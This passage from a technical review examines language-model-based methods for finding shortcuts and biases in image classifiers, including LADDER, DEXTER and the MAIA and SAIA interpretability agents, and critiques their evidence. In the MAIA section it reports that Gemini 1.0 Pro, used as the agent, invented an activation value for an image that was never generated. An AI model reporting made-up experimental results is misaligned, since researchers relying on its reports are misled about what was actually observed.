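### Hypotheses from a language model

Keywords don't capture how the objects in an image are related. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, built a synthetic dataset in which every image of one class shows a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the boxes in the other class are in random positions. Captions for both classes contain the words "yellow", "red" and "box", so a keyword count would find little. A language model given whole captions identified that the classifier depended on the left-right arrangement.

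LADDER also reverses B2T's comparison. It looks for what the correctly classified images of a class have and the failures lack:

1. A linear map, as in Text-To-Concept, carries the classifier's activations for each image into CLIP's space.
2. The average of the mapped activations for the misclassified images is subtracted from the average for the correctly classified ones, which gives a difference vector.
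3. The method retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this vector from a bank of captions or medical reports. The sentences need not belong to the images under study. For one set of chest X-rays, they came from a different collection.
4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute it also writes five test sentences.
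5. Images whose mapped activations are far from the test sentences count as lacking the attribute. If the classifier's error rate on them is at least 10% above the rate for the class, they form an error slice.

A slice is a subgroup of images that share a property and on which the classifier does worse. Earlier methods clustered images to find slices and then named them, whereas LADDER starts with a sentence that defines the slice.

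On Waterbirds, the retrieved sentences mentioned oceans for waterbirds and bamboo forests for landbirds. On X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the sentences mentioned chest tubes, a treatment for the condition. Accuracy was about 98% for patients the method counted as having a tube and 31% for the others. To compare methods, Ghosh and colleagues took the ten images that best fit each predicted slice and counted how many belonged to a slice known in advance. On medical images, they report a 50% improvement over two clustering methods.

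The accuracy gaps are less impressive than they look because step 5 repeats part of step 2. The sentences come from the direction that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones, so sorting images along a similar direction will tend to put the misclassified ones at one end, whatever the sentences mean. For waterbirds, LADDER reports 97.3% accuracy for "flying" and 68.6% for "not flying". Flight may make a waterbird easier to recognise. But the sentences about flying may also be close to pictures of sea and sky, in which case the "not flying" group would mostly contain birds on land backgrounds.

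Separate annotations of which patients had tubes allow a rough check of the chest-tube result. Using those annotations, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes was 60.3%, compared with 31% on the slice defined by text. The two figures may come from different sets of images, but the difference suggests that slicing by similarity can exaggerate a real gap.

The language model's background knowledge is useful but complicates the test. Ghosh and colleagues left dataset names and words such as "water" and "tube" out of the prompt, but GPT-4o could still have been trained on text about these well-known shortcuts, so finding them again is weaker evidence than finding a new one. The prompt also requires each answer to state that the classifier is making mistakes because it is biased towards some attribute, so the language model has to propose a bias even if the failures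 have nothing in common.

LADDER can also use text that doesn't describe the image. Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the records attached to a set of mammograms, and its hypotheses included age and a file setting that determines whether low pixel values appear white or black. Accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and the gap for the file setting was 10%. The groups came directly from the records, which avoids the problem with slicing by similarity.

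### Starting from the task instead of a dataset

B2T and LADDER need labelled images to identify wrong predictions, and someone who downloads a classifier may not have any. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) starts instead from a written description of the task and the list of classes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes that might affect each class and the values each attribute can take. For "birdhouse", one attribute is shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model then writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". The method retrieves 20 images that match the caption, from Bing or from a collection of 12 million web images, and uses the caption as their label.

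The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy for the other values of the same attribute. If a classifier got 80% of rectangular birdhouses right, 70% of cylindrical ones and 50% of spherical ones (invented figures), the score for "spherical" would be 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. In the experiment, one of the ImageNet classifiers did better on rectangular birdhouses and worse on spherical ones.

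Guimard and colleagues tested the method against two datasets that people had annotated with extra attributes. They counted a bias as real if accuracy with and without the attribute differed by more than five points. They compared the method with B2T, which had the advantage of labelled images. The table shows the share of annotated biases that each method found in the right direction, found in the wrong direction or missed.

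| Classifier and method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes, B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| Face attributes, Classifier-to-Bias with Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Classifier-to-Bias with web collection | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

Classifier-to-Bias found more of the annotated biases, but on ImageNet it was wrong as often as right about their direction, meaning whether a classifier is better or worse at, say, unusual poses. One likely reason is the small number of images. With 20 images per caption, a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by five points, which is the threshold for declaring a bias. Guimard and colleagues blame retrieval errors and the breadth of the language model's proposals. When they used CLIP to retrieve CelebA faces with combinations of attributes,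 recall was just above 40% even when they asked for only the closest matches.

The scoring partly explains the high share of missed biases. A proposed bias counted as a match only if its wording was very close to the annotation's, so some correct proposals probably counted as misses. In a second test, a VLM labelled the original validation images with the proposed attributes, and Guimard and colleagues checked whether the same biases appeared. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement on CelebA was 0.22 to 0.25 for their method and 0.10 for B2T. These scores are positive but low, so the output is best treated as a list of possible biases to check with more images.

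### Descriptions that experts can correct

Finding a shortcut in a medical classifier often requires a specialist, who has little time to inspect images one by one. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) use a large VLM as an interpreter between the specialist and a small classifier. Their method, LVLM-VA, selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident. They reason that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real features, so images with a shortcut tend to produce confident predictions.

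For each selected image, a heat map estimates how much every pixel raised the class score, and a clustering step divides the map into a few regions. The VLM, called the Critic, receives the image, the regions and a short description by an expert of how to recognise the class. It writes an assessment of whether each region is relevant. A second model, the Judge, turns the assessment into a yes or no for each region. The irrelevant regions form a mask, and the classifier then trains further with a penalty for depending on them:

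loss = classification error + λ × Σ Aᵢgᵢ²

Here Aᵢ is 1 for a pixel inside the mask and 0 outside, gᵢ measures how strongly the classifier's output changes with that pixel, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The expert writes one description per class and can correct sample verdicts that guide the Judge. The VLM uses these to give feedback on hundreds of images.

One test used knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Among the 256 images classified with the highest confidence, 56% showed a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images classified with the lowest confidence. Selecting by confidence was therefore a good way to find this shortcut. With GPT-4o in both roles, 87% of the regions marked as irrelevant contained part of a tag, and accuracy on the worst group rose by 16 points after the extra training;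 with GPT-5, the figures were 100% and 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, 42% of the marked regions contained a tag, but worst-group accuracy still rose by 9 points, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the verdicts were right. The percentages of marked regions also don't account for tags that the Critic failed to mark.

The second test used photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were common on benign lesions and rare on malignant ones. The Critic marked nearly everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, including regions without a bandage. This is a sensible repair because it can also remove shortcuts that nobody noticed, such as shadows, but it is a vague description of the classifier. A doctor who read it would not learn that bandages were the problem.

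Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a data-science background and some familiarity with medical imaging to judge the output. They agreed with the choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with the Critic's reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they found the heat maps produced after the extra training closer to what they expected. They could judge for themselves whether a region belongs to a knee, but had to rely on the heat map for whether the classifier used it.

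### When the target is a vision-language model

The same pipeline works on VLMs that rank images for a text query. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of images that all fit a query, such as faces for "person". A captioner describes every image, a language model extracts objects and descriptors from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms. The method then compares how often each term occurs among the VLM's top-ranked images and in the whole set. If "smiling" appears in 30% of all captions and 42% of those for top-ranked images, its shift is 12 percentage points. Parent and colleagues report shifts that are statistically distinguishable from zero and, in most of their results, larger than five points.

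For the query "person" on FairFace, the VLM AIMv2 gave unusually high rankings to images whose captions included "Asian woman", "Asian man" or "smiling", with shifts of 18.7, 16.9 and 12.3 points. To check that these shifts came from the models and not from FairFace, Parent and colleagues repeated the test on another collection of faces. Across several models, 14 of 15 shifts went in the same direction as on FairFace. The replication is useful, but both runs relied on captions, so a consistent captioning error could have affected both.

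They also argue that a biased captioner does not reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions a feature in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of the images that don't. If p is the true frequency, the expected frequency in the captions is β + (α − β)p. The observed shift between the two sets is then

observed shift = (α − β) × true shift

If α = 0.8, β = 0.1, and the true frequencies are 30% in the whole set and 50% among the top-scoring images, the frequencies in the captions would be 31% and 45%. That is still an increase, but of 14 percentage points instead of 20.

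The argument assumes that α and β are the same in both sets. Suppose instead that 30% of people smile in both, but the captioner wrongly reports a smile in 20% of the unsmiling faces at the top, compared with 10% overall. The captions would then show 38% and 31%, a seven-point difference even though the true rates are equal. This could easily happen if the top-ranked photographs differ in lighting or pose. Parent and colleagues found broadly similar results with three different captioners, which gives some reassurance, but captioners trained on similar data may share their errors.

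Another test used the 16 SPELUNKA terms with the largest shifts to predict which images a CLIP model would rank in its top 5%. The average AUROC was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some agreement is expected, because the predictor used CLIP's similarities between the images and those terms, and the ranking used its similarities between the same image vectors and the query. Phrases chosen by an older method scored 0.80 on jewellery and 0.88 on pictures of people, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for SPELUNKA. SPELUNKA's terms therefore predict the ranking better than the older method's phrases, but by less than the average alone suggests.

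The Waterbirds test is weaker because it does not show that the target depends on backgrounds. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean" and "trees" as frequent terms in captions of the test images, which shows only that the captioner mentions backgrounds.

### Causes that the selected images cannot separate

These comparisons all use groups of photographs that differ in many ways at once. The B2T keywords for misclassified landbirds include "surfer", "boat" and "kite" as well as "ocean". A classifier that responds only to water would still do badly on pictures with surfers, because the surfers are on water. An auditor can separate the effects of surfers and water by comparing ocean pictures with and without surfers, if the dataset has enough of both. But if two properties always occur together, no selection from that dataset can separate their effects.

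The chest-tube result would have a similar problem even if the annotations were perfect. Doctors tend to insert tubes when a large part of the lung has collapsed, and a large collapse is easier to see on an X-ray. A classifier that ignored tubes could therefore do worse on patients without them. To show that the tube itself matters, someone would have to add or remove it while leaving the lung unchanged.

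A shortcut can also be so consistent that it produces no errors. In one of Koebler and colleagues' datasets, every training image of a handwritten digit has a grey patch in a corner, and the shade depends on the digit. A classifier that relies only on the patch would correctly classify every held-out image from the same source, so B2T would have no misclassified images to caption. Zheng and colleagues' measure would also fail, because they set it to zero when no image of a class lacks the attribute. Retrieving new images, as in Classifier-to-Bias, avoids the dataset's limits, but only for attributes that the language model proposes.

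Captions limit this approach in the same way they limit TExplain, because captioners rarely mention blur, compression or a slight colour cast. SPELUNKA also drops any term that appears fewer than ten times in a dataset, which removes both noise and rare features.

Selecting images by error also misses features that change the score without changing the predicted label, such as a forest background that lowers a typical gull's waterbird score but leaves it positive.

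## Writing reports from synthetic images that excite the classifier

An image generator can separate properties that always occur together in a dataset. For example, it can draw a sea without surfers, and an auditor can then see how the target classifier labels the image. DEXTER, a method by Carnemolla and colleagues, writes a report based on generated images like this one. It needs no photographs or labels, but it needs access to the classifier's weights, whereas Bias-to-Text needs access only to the classifier's outputs.

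### Drawing what a neuron responds to

DEXTER builds on activation maximisation, a technique that changes an image until a chosen neuron, either inside the network or at the output for a class, responds strongly. The search starts from random pixels, calculates whether making each one brighter or darker would raise the activation, adjusts them all slightly and repeats. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. CaffeNet labels the image a bell pepper, but a person cannot recognise anything in it.

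Images optimised to excite a classifier may reveal little about how it handles natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose optimised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' behaviour on natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones.

One remedy is to put an image generator in front of the classifier and optimise the generator's input instead of the pixels, so that the search produces only realistic images. But the generator limits what the search can find. With one earlier generator, a search for "bee" kept producing bees. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffexplainer* that this result reflects the generator's training images and may hide a bias in the classifier.

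Their own method, DiffExplainer, uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image under the guidance of a text prompt. It searches for the prompt t that minimises

average over z of −log p(c | G(z, t))

Here G(z, t) is the image generated from noise z and prompt t, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. Every step uses new noise because a prompt tuned to one noise pattern no longer produces varied images.

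For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer generated flowers without a bee. For "flagpole" it generated the US flag, and for "dog sled" it generated dogs, snow and trees. The bee image is better evidence that flowers affect the output than a caption would be, because the classifier responded to flowers when there was no bee. However, a classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one for a bunch of flowers, and "bee" may be the closest. The image also doesn't show how much flowers add to the score when a bee is present.

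DiffExplainer optimises a soft prompt, a list of vectors that need not match any real words, so people can look at the generated images but cannot read the prompt. Pennisi and colleagues also tried limiting the prompt to real words, and got "a picture of flower cluster" for "bee". DEXTER develops this approach.

### How DEXTER finds its words

DEXTER combines three existing models with the target classifier and leaves all four unchanged:

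1. The search starts with a sentence that has gaps in it, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", usually with five or six gaps.
2. BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, fills the gaps. Left alone, it would choose common words. A soft prompt, here a single vector of 768 numbers placed before the sentence, shifts its guesses. This vector is the only thing the search adjusts.
3. A function called the Gumbel-softmax picks one word per gap in a way that still lets the search calculate how a small change to the soft prompt would alter the result. A fixed table translates the words into CLIP's vocabulary, which the image generator uses.
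4. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, draws an image from the completed sentence.
5. The target classifier scores the image.
6. The search calculates the gradient, meaning how each number in the soft prompt affects the score, by working backwards through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT. It then adjusts the soft prompt.

The activation loss for a class is −log n, where n is the probability that the classifier gives to the class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. For a neuron inside the network, the loss is −n, where n is the neuron's activation.

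This loss alone did not work well. By the time the gradient had passed back through all the models, it was often too small to move the soft prompt, and the search was slow or failed to settle. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss that bypasses the classifier and Stable Diffusion. For each gap i, the search remembers the best word so far, yᵢ, and rewards BERT for predicting it:

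loss = activation loss − Σ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

Here sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability BERT gives that word. In an example from Carnemolla and colleagues' slides, the class is "bee" and the remembered word starts as "human", chosen at random. BERT proposes "flower", and the classifier labels the resulting picture a bee. "Flower" then replaces "human", and BERT becomes more likely to propose it again. The search scores each word by its average loss over all the images it has produced, so that one lucky image does not determine the word's score.

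Stable Diffusion generates 100 new images from the final words, and the activation score is the percentage of them that the classifier assigns to the class. Adding the second loss raised the mean score over 30 ImageNet classes from 11.83% to 75.43% with several gaps, and from 23.73% to 43.93% with one gap.

The size of the improvement suggests that DEXTER works largely by trial and error. BERT generates candidate words, DEXTER keeps the ones that score best on the classifier, and the gradient through the image generator may contribute much less. If so, DEXTER can find only words that BERT generates.

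The search found the planted bias in Waterbirds without seeing the training images. Four runs with one gap, each excluding the words already found, returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words names a bird. The classifier has only two labels, so it must assign one of them even to a picture of the sea. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that bird and background scores roughly add up, so the sea probably also raises the waterbird score when a bird is present. For blond hair in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", and only "woman" and "girl" point to the gender bias.

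### What the search adds to the class name

An auditor could skip the search and ask Stable Diffusion for "a picture of a tiger". Carnemolla and colleagues compared this and two other kinds of text with DEXTER's words, using the attack-resistant ResNet-50 from Salient ImageNet as the target classifier. The crowd workers had judged the five most important activations to be all spurious for 15 of the 30 classes and all core for the other 15, where "core" means that the activation picked out the object itself. The table gives the average activation scores.

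| Text given to Stable Diffusion | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 |
| DEXTER's words | 63.00 | 87.86 |

DEXTER's words improved on the class name by 20 points for the spurious classes and by 1.5 for the core ones. This fits the method's purpose, since a picture of a tiger is enough for a classifier that recognises tigers, but one that relies on a snorkel's usual surroundings may need those in the picture too. The core classes also had little room to improve, because the class name alone already scored 100 in eight of the 15.

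The low scores for the class name may have another explanation. "A picture of a puck", "a picture of a balance beam" and "a picture of a howler monkey" all scored 0. The classifier may depend on the surroundings of these objects, or Stable Diffusion may have drawn the objects badly. "Puck" is also ambiguous on its own. The activation score doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure whether the object was in the picture.

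For each important activation, Pennisi and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the named object in ten generated images, and counted the activation as spurious if the object filled too little of the picture. For animals and other living things, the results agreed with Salient ImageNet in over 80% of cases when the crowd workers had judged a class's activations all core or all spurious. When a class had some of each, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. Pennisi and colleagues blame the drop on the human annotations, which relied on heat maps that often covered several things.

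DEXTER scores higher than the other texts partly because only its words were optimised to make this classifier choose the class. The comparison shows that the search finds effective words, but not that the classifier relies on what those words name. Fifteen classes give only a rough estimate of the gain, because scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 39 points for the class name and 31 for DEXTER on the spurious classes.

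Sometimes the best word is the class name itself. For "patio", one search moved from "head" and "book" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". The classifier labelled every picture generated from the class name alone as a patio, so the search had little to gain from other words. Yet Salient ImageNet lists all five of that class's main activations as spurious, and an auditor can't tell from the word "patio" what they respond to.

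### What gets lost in words

The captions from DiffExplainer scored worst, even though DiffExplainer optimises its images to excite the classifier. The search may have failed for some classes, since Pennisi and colleagues report that it can get stuck and produce unclear images. The captions may also have left out whatever made the images effective. If a particular speckled texture excites a neuron, a caption such as "a pattern of leaves" is not enough to recreate that texture.

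A user study offers some support for this. Carnemolla and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 15 images generated by DEXTER and DiffExplainer. Each image came with a photograph on which a heat map marked the region that drove an activation. Participants chose what the generated image and the marked region had in common: shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or nothing.

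Participants more often saw a conceptual similarity (such as a shared context) in DEXTER's images and a perceptual one (such as shape or colour) in DiffExplainer's. They chose "nothing" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). But the conceptual group included the answer "several elements", which could also mean a match in shape and colour, so the grouping may partly explain DEXTER's advantage in conceptual similarity.

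The result makes sense because, for single activations, DEXTER fills only one gap in its prompt. A word like "snow" specifies a kind of scene, and Stable Diffusion fills in the rest with what is typical of snowy pictures. DiffExplainer's soft prompt can specify an unusual texture or an exact shade that no common word describes. Its images of single activations are often abstract, so they are harder to name but may be closer to what excites the neuron. An auditor who sees only DEXTER's output could therefore miss a dependence on texture or colour, or mistake it for a dependence on an object that usually has that texture or colour.

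The participants judged resemblance to a highlighted region, so any uncertainty in the heat maps also affects the study's results. The study also doesn't measure how good the match was in absolute terms. In an earlier study by Pennisi and colleagues, 100 computer science students rated the resemblance between similar regions and DiffExplainer's images at 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. That was higher than the 2.40 for the exaggerated images Singla and Feizi had used for Salient ImageNet, but only about the middle of the scale.

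### From fifty images to a report

To write a report on a class, DEXTER runs the search with several gaps and collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini describes each image in a sentence. In a second call, it receives the class name and the 50 captions and writes about the attributes the classifier uses. The prompt for this call requires the report to end with a verdict on whether the class is biased and, unlike LADDER's prompt, allows the answer "not biased".

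The second call never receives the images, so it cannot check the captions or identify details they omit. It also receives no scores showing which images excited the classifier most, and no captions of images the classifier rejected. If 40 of the 50 captions mention a smile, the classifier may respond to smiles, or Stable Diffusion may tend to draw smiling people. The reports depend on what BERT proposes, what Stable Diffusion draws and what the captioner mentions, as well as on the classifier, although Carnemolla and colleagues say the reports reflect only the classifier's internal representations and decision-making.

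Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER on four ImageNet classifiers, and the results give some evidence that its verdicts depend on the classifier. DEXTER found bias for "jeep" in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the version trained to resist malicious changes to images. In all four classifiers, it classed "lion" as unbiased and "baseball player" as biased. A difference in verdicts between classifiers is informative only if repeated runs on the same classifier agree.

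### Reports on classifiers with a known bias

A stronger test uses classifiers whose training data contain a known bias. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two networks on FairFace photographs to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each age group, while the other had more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one.

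The four reports, one for each classifier and age group, were right about gender to the extent that only the two on the biased classifier raised it. But the report on that classifier's younger group listed gender third, after skin tone and facial features, and mentioned only a "slight focus on the overrepresentation of male subjects". Nobody had planted a skin-tone bias. Skin tone may have been so prominent because the captioning prompt calls for "ethnicity features and age features" whenever the subject is a person.

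The report on the biased classifier's older group noted that the images showed mostly women and that the people looked too young for their fifties. A simple explanation is that the classifier was using gender in place of age, so a young woman could count as 50–59. That would have been the report's most useful finding, but it instead suggested that the classifier had absorbed "societal standards that equate youthfulness with attractiveness", which the captions could not establish.

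The table shows how people and GPT-4 rated the reports from 1 to 5, and how similar each report was to one that the same pipeline generated from training photographs. A model that compares the meaning of texts scored the similarity, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Report | People's rating | GPT-4's rating | GPT-4's factual consistency score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier, age 20–29 | 4.20 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 0.92 |
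| Balanced classifier, age 20–29 | 3.89 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
| Biased classifier, age 50–59 | 4.10 | 4.63 | 3.66 | 0.91 |
| Balanced classifier, age 50–59 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 3.68 | 0.91 |

These ratings are high, but the raters knew the answer. For the first report, they read that the training data had too many men, then judged whether the text accurately identified the gender bias. A rater could reasonably approve of any report that mentioned men somewhere. People gave their highest rating to the report that put gender third. GPT-4 received the same instructions as the human raters, so its ratings have the same weakness. A better test would hide which classifier each report described and ask readers to work it out.

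Carnemolla and colleagues also found GPT-4's ratings statistically equivalent to people's, but they counted differences of up to half a point as equivalent. The averages, 4.48 and 4.01, differ by 0.47, and the ratings of one report differ by 0.91.

The similarity scores are even harder to interpret. Both reports in each pair came from the same captioner and the same writer, followed the same template and discussed the same age group, so they would probably be similar whatever the classifier had learned. If the score mostly reflected this shared style, it would be high for both the biased and the balanced classifier. Comparing the biased classifier's report with the balanced classifier's would give a baseline. Even a perfect match with the training photographs would show only that the report describes the data.

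### Tests for misleading prompts and invented details

Carnemolla and colleagues ran two further tests on the 30 ImageNet classes to see whether the other models were distorting the results. In the first, they gave the search a misleading start, for example by setting the remembered word for "tiger" to "lion". The average activation score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 for the usual start.

This is good evidence that the search can recover from a bad first word, but weaker evidence about lasting biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion. The search usually starts from a random word anyway, and "lion" is arguably closer to "tiger" than most random words are. If Stable Diffusion nearly always adds trees to pictures of monkeys, it will do so from any starting word, and the trees will end up in the captions. The score would not reveal this, because it measures only whether the classifier chooses the right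 class.

The second test checked whether the reports mention things that affect the classifier. GPT-4o mini extracted up to five visual cues from each report, and Stable Diffusion generated 100 images from the class name plus those cues. The average activation score rose from 64.73 with the class name alone to 81.06 with the cues added, a gain of 16.33 points (95% confidence interval 7.43 to 25.24). Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven and fell for three. The table shows some of the larger changes.

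| Class | Cues from the report | Class name alone | With the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | women wearing miniskirts | 19 | 100 |
| Puck | ice hockey gameplay, player confrontations | 0 | 79 |
| Snorkel | young individuals, sharks | 41 | 94 |
| Space bar | grid layouts with framed artworks, black-and-white imagery | 6 | 57 |
| Rifle | people in dark clothing, jackets, sunglasses, aiming | 85 | 68 |

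The gain makes it unlikely that the reports are mostly invention. Extra detail alone does not seem to explain the gain, because ChatGPT's descriptions, written without access to the classifier, scored slightly below the class name. In the "space bar" report, framed artworks have nothing to do with keyboards, but a grid of them looks something like rows of keys, so the report may have picked up a pattern that the classifier really uses.

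But the test doesn't show which cue made the difference, since most prompts added several at once. The cues may also help Stable Diffusion more than they help the classifier. "Women wearing miniskirts" repeats the class name and probably produces clearer pictures of miniskirts. "Ice hockey gameplay" specifies which kind of puck to draw. In both cases, the score could rise even if the classifier responded only to the object. A fairer comparison would use cues about typical surroundings, written by someone who knew nothing about the classifier.

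Carnemolla and colleagues accept that the cues for "rifle" were wrong and count the other 27 classes, which had equal or higher scores, as evidence that the reports are grounded. The seven classes that stayed at 100 cannot support that, because their scores had no room to rise. The test also doesn't check the verdict on bias. A report could correctly mention sharks but wrongly claim that the classifier depends on them when a snorkel is in plain view. Checking that claim would require comparing the scores for images of the same snorkel with and without the sharks.

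## Agents that test their descriptions by experiment

DEXTER does not test the claims in its report, but an agent can test its own descriptions by experiment. Here, an agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results, and decides which experiments to run and when to stop.

### How MAIA runs an experiment

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an agent called MAIA around GPT-4V, an instruction-tuned VLM from OpenAI. GPT-4V receives a written task, such as describing what a neuron responds to, and a manual for a set of Python functions. One function runs the network under audit and returns the neuron's activation for any image, with the most active region highlighted. The others let MAIA:

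- retrieve the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most;
- generate an image from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion;
- edit an image by written instruction with InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model;
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe some images or summarise what they share;
- save results to a log for later experiments.

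MAIA usually starts by retrieving the top images. It then writes a list of hypotheses and a short program to test them. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the images and activations. MAIA uses these results to revise the list and write another program. When it is confident in a hypothesis, it gives a final description.

In one experiment, MAIA generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to see whether a neuron responded to the tie in both. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse, a combination that a photograph collection is unlikely to contain. If an edit changes only the horns, any change in activation is evidence that the horns affect it and are not just associated with it.

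Edits often change the wrong thing. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object, left the intended one in place or altered too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion could still draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told MAIA to ask for objects to be replaced rather than removed, for example by swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt, but some edits still failed and led MAIA to wrong conclusions.

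### Whether the experiments improve the descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. For each description, they generated images that should excite the neuron if the description was right, along with neutral images that should not, and measured the activations. On ResNet-152, the images meant to excite the neuron produced an average activation of 3.50 for MAIA's descriptions and 2.99 for those of MILAN, which describes a neuron using only the images that activate it most. Descriptions by human researchers, who used MAIA's tools on a quarter of the neurons, averaged 4.15.

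MAIA compares less favourably with CLIP-Dissect, which also runs no experiments. CLIP-Dissect's exciting images averaged 3.37, but its neutral images also activated the neurons less, at 1.14 compared with 1.33 for MAIA. The gap between exciting and neutral images was therefore slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect, as it was on a ResNet-50 from CLIP. MAIA was clearly ahead only on the third network, DINO, which was trained on images without labels.

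A test with real photographs gives better evidence for MAIA. People read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of ImageNet photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On ResNet-152, they were right 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 66.0% with MILAN's and 85.5% with the human researchers'. MAIA also scored between MILAN and the human researchers on the other two networks.

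Another experiment was closer to an audit. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed appears on a particular background, and in the test images the pairings change. They took 50 informative neurons from the last layer and had MAIA select those that respond to one breed on any background, which left 22. The table shows the test accuracy after they retrained the final layer on selected neurons, using data with the original bias.

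| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| The 50 informative neurons | 77.9% |
| 23 chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of top images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The last two rows show the same language model with and without experiments, so the difference of almost 15 points suggests that the experiments helped. But MAIA also had other advantages. Its instructions defined a spurious neuron and listed the backgrounds in the dataset, though not which breed appeared with which background. GPT-4V on its own only wrote descriptions, and the researchers picked out the ones about dogs. MAIA also generated its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Spawrious images came from version 1.4, so its test images probably resembled the training data more closely than they would for a classifier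 trained on real photographs.

MAIA can also investigate a class score instead of a neuron. In a test that Rott Shaham and colleagues call exploratory, it looked for settings in which an ImageNet classifier gave a class a lower score even though the object was present. The test found only broad categories of failure, and for some classes, such as "flagpole", the classifier behaved uniformly on MAIA's images. The researchers warn that finding no bias does not show that there is none.

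*AnyBottle* (October 2026) labels visual concepts with a compact version of MAIA that can run on local models. It prompts this version to conclude after 25 rounds.

### Confirmation bias

An agent that chooses its own experiments can favour the ones that support its current hypothesis. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the retrieved photographs. MAIA then stopped testing and gave an overly specific description based on that picture. The picture had many properties besides being underwater, and MAIA had not varied any of them separately.

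This may be partly because MAIA's instructions call for revising its hypotheses only if an experiment produces higher activations than before. If an image that should excite the neuron doesn't, that is evidence against the hypothesis, but under this rule it is not a reason to revise it. The fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes images is meant to limit confirmation bias, but MAIA controls when that copy is used.

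The choice of language model also matters. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the new model sometimes invented results. After an experiment with a dog standing on grass, it reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat lying on grass, an image that nobody had generated. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may do this less often.

A model asked to reconsider its answer may not process the images again. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) studies VLMs that reflect on an answer after the visual evidence has changed, and warns that they can reuse outdated text instead of using the new evidence. An agent that carries hypotheses from one experiment to the next could have the same problem.

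### SAIA's self-evaluation

Li and colleagues built SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, to test a conclusion before accepting it. It searches in much the same way as MAIA, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model. SAIA's instructions also drop the rule about higher activations. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second stage begins:

1. A separate copy of a language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images should show the object, but only the first ten should have the feature in question.
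2. An image generator draws the images, and the target classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns the description.
4. Otherwise, SAIA receives the 20 images with their prompts and scores, along with the ten real photographs that scored highest. It writes new hypotheses and starts another search.

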